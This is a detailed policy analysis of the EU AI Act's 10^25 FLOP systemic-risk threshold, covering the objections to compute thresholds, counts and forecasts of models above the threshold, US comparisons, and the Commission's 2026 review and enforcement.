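Congress has not replaced the order's figure with one of its own. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its preemption clause could affect the laws of California and New York, and perhaps that of Illinois, which had also enacted frontier-AI legislation by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

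Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill's duties would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). There is no firm evidence that it would write 10^26 into federal law. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

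A federal definition could also change the state laws. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. Its recommendations must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this, which favours keeping some measure of compute. The department can only recommend a new figure, but the European Commission can adopt one itself.

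### What the spread of 10^26 means for the EU

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use 10^26 and repeat the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which suggests that they took the figure from the order. The order set it as an interim figure and gave no reason for it, so its repeated use is weaker evidence for the number than independent agreement would be.

They do make the EU threshold more conspicuous. The table shows how the rules treat three models, assuming each is available in the EU, California and New York.

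| Model | US order, while in force | AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No report | Stricter tier, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Not covered |
| Language model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Reports | Stricter tier, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Covered, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Protein model, 10^24 FLOP | Reports | No presumption | Not covered |

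The companies with the largest models have passed both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, so the difference matters mainly for developers with smaller models. A developer that passes 10^25 and increases its training compute at the usual rate is subject to the EU's stricter rules for about 20 months before either state law applies. Many such developers are smaller companies than the leaders, but the EU does not ease their obligations based on revenue.

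Raising the EU figure to 10^26, as the experts who chaired the code of practice have suggested, would remove most of this difference. Some would remain because the EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the state laws do not mention. For example, a developer might use 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 6 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The EU total would be 1.03 × 10^26. If California leaves out the data generation, its total would be 9.8 × 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold.

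The Commission would also need a reason that the AI Act recognises. Article 51 lets it amend the threshold in light of technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and matching American law is not among these examples. The Commission could argue that 10^26 better reflects the state of the art, but it would need evidence from the models themselves.

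## Objections that training compute does not measure systemic risk

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP makes sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to which models are dangerous. Companies disputed that it is within days of the presidency's October 2023 plan, and researchers have continued to do so since.

The AI Act uses training compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities, and those capabilities as evidence of systemic risk. A critic can agree that compute is evidence of capabilities but still reject the step from capabilities to systemic risk.

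### Equal compute, unequal care

In its October 2023 lobbying paper, Google argued that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if one is safer. Its example compared a model whose developer examines the data for errors and bias, tests the model continuously and keeps evaluating it after release with a model whose developer does much less.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker made the same point about safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the essay's arguments to policymakers.

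The example is correct, but it does not show that the wrong models end up in the stricter tier. A regulator cannot tell from outside which of the two developers was careful. The tier requires developers to evaluate their models and assess the risks, which produces the evidence needed to tell the two apart, so there is good reason to apply these requirements to both.

Google's example is a stronger argument against using compute to decide how much each provider must do once its model is in the tier. Heim and Koessler agree that compute should not decide this, and think the codes of practice can require less of a provider whose evaluations reveal little danger.

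### Whether compute predicts capability

The European AI Forum, which represents European AI companies, went further in a joint statement with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic on 24 October 2023, the day of the fourth trilogue. They denied that the number of FLOPS correlates with a model's capabilities, except that a high number may mean the model is large.

The statement's description of FLOPS is careless. It defines the term as a speed, then uses it for the total computation "required to train" a model. It also links FLOPS to ordinary processors rather than graphics chips, although developers train large models mainly on graphics chips and similar accelerators.

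The claim that training compute does not measure systemic risk is too strong. Google opposed the threshold but conceded that capability increased with scale when the model's design, training algorithm and data stayed the same. Hooker, the most thorough critic, accepts that adding compute has been the most dependable way to improve performance.

Hooker mainly questions how well scaling laws predict performance on practical tasks. Code generation has improved fairly steadily across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Compute can therefore suggest that a model is capable in general without showing whether it can plan a cyberattack. This makes compute an acceptable basis for presuming general capability, but a poor one for claiming that a particular danger begins at 10^25 FLOP.

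Hooker also points out that a single threshold treats different kinds of model unequally. A multilingual model needs more compute than a monolingual one to perform equally well in any one language. This is awkward for the EU, which has 24 official languages, because a developer that adds Estonian and Maltese may move closer to the threshold without making its model more dangerous.

The European AI Forum proposed sorting models by openness instead. A developer that published its model, the documentation needed to analyse its risks and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties. Developers of closed models would have faced outside red-teaming and audits. Openness is no better as a measure of risk, because the developer of a dangerous model could have avoided the red-teaming and audits by publishing it. Publishing a model does, however, let more people examine it.

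### Better algorithms and better data

A more durable objection is that the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Google raised it in 2023, citing the strong performance of small models such as Mistral 7B. It also cited LoRA, but this is weaker evidence because LoRA reduces the resources needed to adapt an existing model, not those needed to train the original. In January 2024, Kutterer concluded that a FLOP threshold would "decay over time", since smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones.

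Hooker reports that on a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, better training methods and new model designs.

These comparisons overstate the case against a compute threshold, because they measure size in parameters. A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains for long enough. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^23, roughly half as much. If the smaller model performs better, ranking the two by compute instead of parameters gives the correct order.

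*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how much compute would be needed in December 2026, if the trend had continued, to match performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023.

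| Time for the required compute to halve | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | about 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 8 months | about 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 14 months | about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Even at the slowest estimated rate, the compute needed for that performance falls well below the threshold. But the estimates differ by a factor of 25, so a regulator would not know how far to lower the threshold to keep pace with algorithmic progress.

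DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful test. According to its technical report, the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and less than a sixth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported these scores against GPT-4o, the model that Hobbhahn and colleagues later used to illustrate the bar for high-impact capabilities:

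| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 75.9% | 72.6% |
| GPQA-diamond (expert science questions) | 59.1% | 49.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 74.6% |

DeepSeek trained its model with far less compute than the threshold and published the weights. The model outperformed a leading commercial model from seven months earlier. It may not have matched the most advanced models available then, because OpenAI had already released o1, which was stronger at reasoning. Still, the case shows that a model can come close to the most advanced ones without triggering the presumption.

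Heim and Koessler expected algorithms to improve gradually, and they argue that a threshold would have to fall no faster than algorithms improve. The same capability may become less dangerous if defences improve, for instance because companies use AI to fix software flaws before attackers find them.

Regulators could address this objection by counting "effective compute", the number of operations that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. If DeepSeek's methods were four times as efficient as those of a chosen reference year, V3's effective compute would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this measure for now. Someone would have to choose the test of performance, nobody could calculate the result reliably before training, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals.

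### Distillation, reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The European AI Forum also warned that a compute threshold would allow "easy circumvention", but did not describe a method. Cutting compute alone produces a weaker model, but Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that reduce training compute without weakening the model. Developers use these techniques for commercial reasons, so a model may stay below the threshold even if its developer never meant to avoid the law.

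Distillation is one of these techniques. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They suggest that regulators assume distillation cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might be treated as if it had used 2 × 10^25. They caution that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

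A company can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. They estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. With a 76% reduction, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 5 × 10^24.

Reinforcement learning is harder to assess. Developers reward a model for good answers to problems and adjust its parameters accordingly. DeepSeek used this method to turn the base version of V3 into a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. On a difficult mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with almost 2.8 million for V3.

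That is an increase of about 5%, so counting reinforcement learning barely changes the total, although the model improved greatly. R1 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so part of its gain comes from more computation per question.

The largest omission from the EU's count is inference, the computation a model performs when it is used. A model can use more inference to work through a problem in steps, or to generate many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can usually replace about 99% of training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. They think inference could replace even more training compute in mathematics and programming.

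The user pays for the extra computation with every question, so this is an expensive way to run a popular chatbot. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as the design of one cyberattack, might be able to afford it.

The table sets the estimates beside the EU's counting rules.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Does the cumulative count include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Required compute halves about every eight months | No adjustment for efficiency |
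| Distillation | Saves up to 90% of training compute | The new model's training and private synthetic data count, but the parent's training does not |
| Model expansion | Saves 20% to 76% | Yes, including the original model's training |
| Reinforcement learning | Large gains on some tasks for little compute | Yes |
| Extra inference | Can replace about 99% of training compute | No, except to generate private training data |

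Hooker wrote in 2024 that compute thresholds completely ignored such improvements. That claim is too broad when applied to the EU rule, partly because Hooker groups distillation with inference, although distillation involves training a new model. But the rule counts only the operations a developer performed, so it can miss the gains from a technique that achieves more with each operation, even when it includes the technique's compute.

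Heim and Koessler thought techniques applied after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Pistillo and Villalobos's figures for inference are less reassuring. By 2026, Hacker and colleagues thought advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency had challenged the threshold before the EU had properly put it into practice.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as threats to compute-based rules. It relies on Hooker and on Pistillo and Villalobos for these points, so it is evidence that the objection has persisted but does not independently confirm how serious the objection is.

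### Risks that depend on use

The objections about efficiency accept that capable models are the ones to worry about. Google had questioned that assumption, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) does too. It argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk once someone builds it into critical infrastructure, while a model above the threshold might pose none.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, including those in critical infrastructure, apply regardless of training compute. Heim and Koessler argue, as a central part of their defence, that most requirements in a full AI law should not depend on compute, and that rules for applications are the right place to deal with discrimination in hiring or education.

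This answers Carey's example better than it answers the general objection, because the high-risk rules apply to one system at a time, while Hacker and colleagues are concerned with failures that arise between systems. If many financial institutions use models trained on similar data, the models may react in the same way to a shock and make it worse. This can happen even if none of the models is large or unusually capable, so measuring each model's compute would not reveal the danger.

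Critics also point out that people have used image models well behind the frontier to produce fake nude pictures, and that older AI systems in banking have caused recurring failures. Hooker adds that developers often combine models with search tools, other software or other models, so the finished system can do things that none of its parts can do alone.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4 listed risks such as false information, bias, help with weapons and loss of privacy, but Kutterer noted that most had already appeared in smaller models. The clearest new risk was that GPT-4 could be linked to other systems to get around its safeguards. The Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models, so it is unclear how many of the listed risks qualify.

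In a partial answer, Hacker and colleagues read the definition as referring to the level of a risk rather than its category. Assistance with biological weapons could qualify as a systemic risk if advanced models give attackers much more of it than older models do. Discrimination might not qualify, however serious the harm, if old and new models discriminate to about the same degree. Compute may therefore be a fair guide to risks that grow with capability but a poor guide to risks from wide or careless use.

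Critics disagree about whether the model rules break with the rest of the Act. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, considers one-dimensional compute thresholds a significant departure from a law originally built around the context of use. Kutterer had concluded in January 2024 that the stricter tier still fitted a risk-based law, because systemic risks are inherently not confined to one application. Both can be right, since a law may reasonably cover risks that have no single context and still use a crude measure to identify them.

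### Compute as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler's main defence is that a compute threshold serves as an "initial filter", a simple first test that selects a few models for closer examination, and so does not have to measure risk itself. They compare it with ecological assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which proceed to a full study only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

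In the August 2024 version of their paper, they applied this argument to Hooker's conclusion that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. They thought Hooker's essay had misjudged the purpose of a threshold, which was never supposed to reduce risk by itself but to lead to evaluations and safeguards that would.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives another reason to expect the filter to select the right models. The most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in them first. Better algorithms do not necessarily change this, since the leading developers can use them too. Compute may therefore rank a given year's models fairly well, even if a fixed number of operations corresponds to a different level of capability a few years later.

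The defence answers Google's example of the careful and careless developers. It also weakens the objection that particular abilities are unpredictable, because deciding that a model should be checked doesn't require knowing in advance what it can do.

Although a provider can seek an exemption for a harmless model above the compute threshold, the provider of a dangerous model below it has no express duty to run the evaluations that might lead the Commission to designate the model. DeepSeek-V3 and the evidence on distillation and inference make it more likely that the threshold will miss dangerous models.

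Evaluating the largest models still gives some protection. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, regulators learn that models trained with less compute may have it before long. But the warning places no duty on the companies that build those models.

The Act also attaches more duties to its compute threshold than Heim and Koessler would. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must reduce risks and secure the model, as well as examine it. The weak link between compute and risk matters more when compute alone triggers more duties. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards triggered by compute, provided a company can drop them once evaluations show they are unnecessary.

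Hacker and colleagues suggest a different justification for the threshold. Legislators may limit the most demanding duties to models above a certain amount of compute to spare small companies, give everyone a clear rule or focus limited staff on the most likely sources of harm. These are good reasons for a threshold even if smaller models can also pose systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues want the Act to define systemic risk separately from the set of models that have extra duties, so that nobody mistakes the limit on those duties for a finding about which models are dangerous. This seems the most accurate account of what the 10^25 threshold does, though separating the two would require new legislation.

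Even some who want alternatives accept compute for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports compute as an imperfect proxy. It considers training data volume a worse guide, because quality matters more than quantity, and acknowledges that benchmarks change too quickly to give legal certainty on their own. It asks for a route based on capabilities alongside the compute threshold.

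Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the models scoring in the top 5% to 10% on an index that combined compute with tests for the risks that concerned them. Hooker compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. The index would reduce the dependence on compute, and the percentage cutoff would ensure that some models were always examined.

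A percentage has its own problems. If developers released 200 models in a year, regulators would examine 10 to 20 of them. If developers released 800, regulators would examine 40 to 80, even if all the additional models were small and harmless. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would be near the top, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

Heim and Koessler describe a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the time. If that model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Under their proposal, regulators could still change the result as they learned more about which models were dangerous. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also proposes dynamic adjustment, supported by regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators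 and expert groups. Such a threshold would keep the tier focused on the frontier, but it would not address efficient models that achieve similar results with much less compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold, by contrast, captures more models every year.

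## Objections to where the line was drawn, and how many models have crossed it

Someone can accept training compute as a rough filter and still think 10^25 FLOP is the wrong threshold. Early critics disagreed about whether it was too high or too low. One wanted 10^24 because he thought smaller models were already dangerous, while another expected 10^25 to cover far more companies than legislators intended. Later counts of models allow a partial test of both views.

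### The case for 10^24

On 10 December 2023, two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* called the threshold "too high". Hacker, a German law professor who later co-wrote the analysis of systemic risk discussed above, wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act. The stricter tier would then have included large models already on the market, and he named GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard.

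Hacker argued that models trained with 10^24 FLOP already posed safety and cybersecurity risks too serious to leave to self-regulation. The threshold mattered so much to him because he considered the duties below it, mainly on transparency and copyright, far too weak. He would have required every provider of a foundation model to secure it, red-team it and run a system for preventing illegal output, which would have made the level of the threshold much less important.

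He also argued that it is cheaper for one developer to fix a fault in a model than for a thousand companies to fix it in their products. This is a good reason to put duties on model developers, but it is not a reason to choose 10^24 over any other figure.

Hacker relied on The Future Society's estimate that compliance would add about 1%, or €0.8 million, to the cost of developing a model at 10^24 FLOP, which he thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford. The share is small because the group assumed that developers buy their chips. At the rental price that Jack Clark later assumed, the computation alone would cost about $0.7 million, roughly as much as compliance. Salaries and data add a lot to a real budget, so compliance would not double the total, but it could add well over 1% for a small company that rents its chips.

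Hacker wanted even stricter rules for open models. He recommended minimum standards from 10^24 FLOP and a ban on publishing the weights of capable models from around 10^23, because users can easily remove the safety measures from a model they have downloaded. The Commission later chose 10^23 as its rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so a ban starting there would have ended the open release of most models that the Act covers.

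His proposal for a delegated act also fits the final law badly. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold so that it continues "to reflect the state of the art". In December 2023 the state of the art was GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 was well behind it. A threshold of 10^24 would have presumed that GPT-3.5 matched the most advanced models. Only legislators can change the definition of high-impact capabilities to cover less advanced models that might also be dangerous.

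The companies Hacker named soon passed the higher threshold anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and that Google used 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The difference between the two thresholds still matters for efficient models. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, are below the Act's threshold but would have exceeded Hacker's.

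### The case that 10^25 was too low

In March 2024 Clark compared his cost estimates, roughly $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $100 million for 10^26, with what companies were spending. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. Governments would also need staff who could interpret the test results for all these models.

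Clark had an interest in the threshold as a co-founder of Anthropic, whose newest model was above it on Epoch AI's estimate. But his example was a new European model, Mistral Large, which he guessed had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI agrees, estimating that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Like Clark's guess, this figure is inferred, in this case from the known cost of training and a cloud provider's prices. If it is 10% too high, the model could fall below the threshold. If the estimate is right, Mistral went from below 10^24 to above 10^25 FLOP within about three months of the deal. At the usual rate of growth, it would not have got there until August 2025.

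France wanted the Commission to update the threshold before the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and wanted a rebuttal mechanism, although the Act already contains one.

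In December 2023 governments could accept the 10^25 threshold knowing that no European model was near it. France probably changed its mind because Mistral grew rapidly, though this explanation appears in neither report.

### Counts of models above 10^25

The table combines the counts from December 2023 with later ones.

| Date | Models at about 10^25 FLOP or more | Models above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
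| December 2023 | One to three | None known | The Future Society and others |
| End of March 2024 | A few | None known | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | At least 2 | Epoch AI |

The last four rows all depend on Epoch AI's data, so they do not confirm one another. Epoch AI counts models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Act presumes systemic risk only above that figure. The American start-up Inflection reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2, which may therefore fall outside the presumption.

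Twelve developers trained the 33 models. Seven American companies account for 26 of them, led by OpenAI with eight, Google with six and Anthropic with five. Three Chinese companies trained four, and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one. Mistral trained the only two European models on the list, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2.

Clark's prediction has held up well, though it can't be checked exactly because the Commission never published the number of companies it expected to regulate. In December 2023 outsiders could name at most three developers over the threshold, and about eighteen months later they could name four times as many. One was an oil company, which supports Clark's point that companies well beyond the leading laboratories could afford to reach the threshold.

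The count is approximate because many developers do not publish the details needed to calculate compute. Epoch AI estimates some totals from hardware or cost, and others from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the true figure, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out.

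The number of models the Act regulates will also differ from Epoch AI's count. A developer has no duties under the Act for a model it doesn't offer in the EU, and one model on the list, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total must be higher now. The Commission could settle how many models the Act regulates by publishing its own list of systemic-risk models.

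The largest model on the list, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. When xAI released it in February 2025, it became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26.

If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since Grok-3, the largest model of December 2026 was trained with about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 600 times the EU threshold. This is an extrapolation, and the leading developers seldom publish figures that would confirm it.

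### Forecasts

In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast the number of models above each threshold at the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* made a similar forecast, mainly for the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from the money spent on chips, the computation each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other models' training runs will be spread below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year and counts how many exceed the threshold. In the median case, the largest run grows 4.6-fold and the number of notable models released grows 18% each year.

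| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The ranges in the first two rows are 90% confidence intervals. Those in the last two come from Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios, which differ in how much companies invest and how many of them keep up with the leader.

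None of these forecasts has yet reached its date. The forecast for 10^25 can still be roughly checked, because it implies growth from about 30 models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028. The total would reach about 65 by December 2026 if it grew by a constant percentage, or about 90 if developers added the same number of models every month. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. This is consistent with either growth pattern but too vague to distinguish between them.

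Epoch AI's method is likely to undercount models well behind the frontier, because it includes only notable ones. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and classed only 156 of them as notable. As the largest models move further beyond 10^25 FLOP, counts at that level will have the same problem.

Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either expand its capacity or let the threshold rise. But hundreds of models may come from fewer companies, and each company can use many of the same staff and procedures for every model it releases. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers.

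### What a higher figure would change

Epoch AI gives a compute estimate for 25 of its 33 models. The next table shows how many of the 25 would remain at or above various thresholds.

| Threshold | Models | Developers | European models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are the two models left at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Some of the eight models without a compute estimate, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also exceed it. A smaller increase, to 4 × 10^25, would have freed Mistral from the presumption in 2025 and left only large American companies subject to it. Counting newer models would make all of these numbers higher today.

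Raising the threshold would change the presumption but not the definition of high-impact capabilities. A model belongs in the tier if it matches the most advanced models, however little compute its developer used. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, two models that each took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would both fall below it. One might be two years old and far behind the leading models, while the other is new and, because of better methods, as capable as the best available. Neither would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the newer model would still belong in the tier.

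| | Threshold at 10^25 | Threshold at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, far behind the leaders | In the tier unless the provider rebuts the presumption, for which it has a good case | Outside the tier unless the Commission designates it |
| Efficient new model, level with the leaders | In the tier | Still in the tier by definition, but its provider has no duty under the guidelines to notify the Commission |

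A higher threshold would bring the presumption back into line with the definition for the older model, whose provider would no longer have to argue against it. It would also shift the work on the efficient model to the Commission, which would have to find the model and show that it matched the leading models, without an official test.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the compute threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives companies and regulators a specific cutoff. If that is right, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would lead many providers to treat models below it as outside the systemic-risk tier. The Commission could limit this effect by adopting capability benchmarks when it raises the threshold, as Article 51 allows.

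Article 51 gives those who want a higher figure a stronger legal argument than Hacker had for a lower one. Under it, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty as well as a power to do so. In 2023 the Commission defended 10^25 as capturing the most advanced models of the time, and by early 2025 one model had used 46 times as much compute. Better algorithms support a lower figure because they achieve the same results with less compute, though the leading developers can use them too. French and German companies would welcome a lighter burden, but under Article 51 that is not a reason to amend the thresholds.

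### Status of the figure

As of early December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, and there was no public record of a draft delegated act to change it. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had planned to brief member states on updating the threshold at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law because it could change the threshold by itself.

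An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This suggests the Commission expected to keep relying on compute for some time. By April it had still not committed to a new figure, despite requests from experts and governments.

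Legislators left Article 51, which sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus restates how the Commission can change the threshold. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 51 runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke the power at any time. A delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. A new threshold adopted in December 2026 would normally apply from March 2027 at the earliest, or June if one institution asked for more time. It could apply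 sooner only if both said in advance that they would not object.

Most leading Western developers have signed the code of practice. A separate amendment in the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU, a power Hacker had praised in 2023. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. In the new preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a provider complies with the law.

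Legislators also promised that the AI Office will receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Of the two options Epoch AI described, they chose more regulatory capacity, at least formally, and left the threshold to the Commission.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. Stan notes that these powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and that it can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

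The presumption now has financial consequences for providers of models above 10^25 FLOP. A provider that considers the threshold outdated must still notify the Commission, and must carry out the extra duties unless it obtains an exemption. The review of the threshold does not suspend these obligations. Even if the Commission later raises the figure, it could still try to fine a provider for ignoring the rules that applied before the change.

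Developers released almost all the models in Epoch AI's count before August 2025. If those models were already on the EU market by then, their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement in 2026 therefore mainly concerns newer models, for which no public count exists.

Signing the code of practice helps a provider show how it complies but does not guarantee that the Commission will agree. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can create a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. Euronews reported that Meta, which trained two of the models on Epoch AI's list, did not sign the code. Meta therefore has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

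The AI Office cannot examine dozens of models equally closely, and people are already arguing over which risks should come first. The German MEP Axel Voss told Euronews that the Office lacked capacity and should align its work with the Commission's enforcement of platform law. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against the Office spending all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. A higher threshold would give the Office fewer models to examine, but it would still have to decide which risks to investigate.
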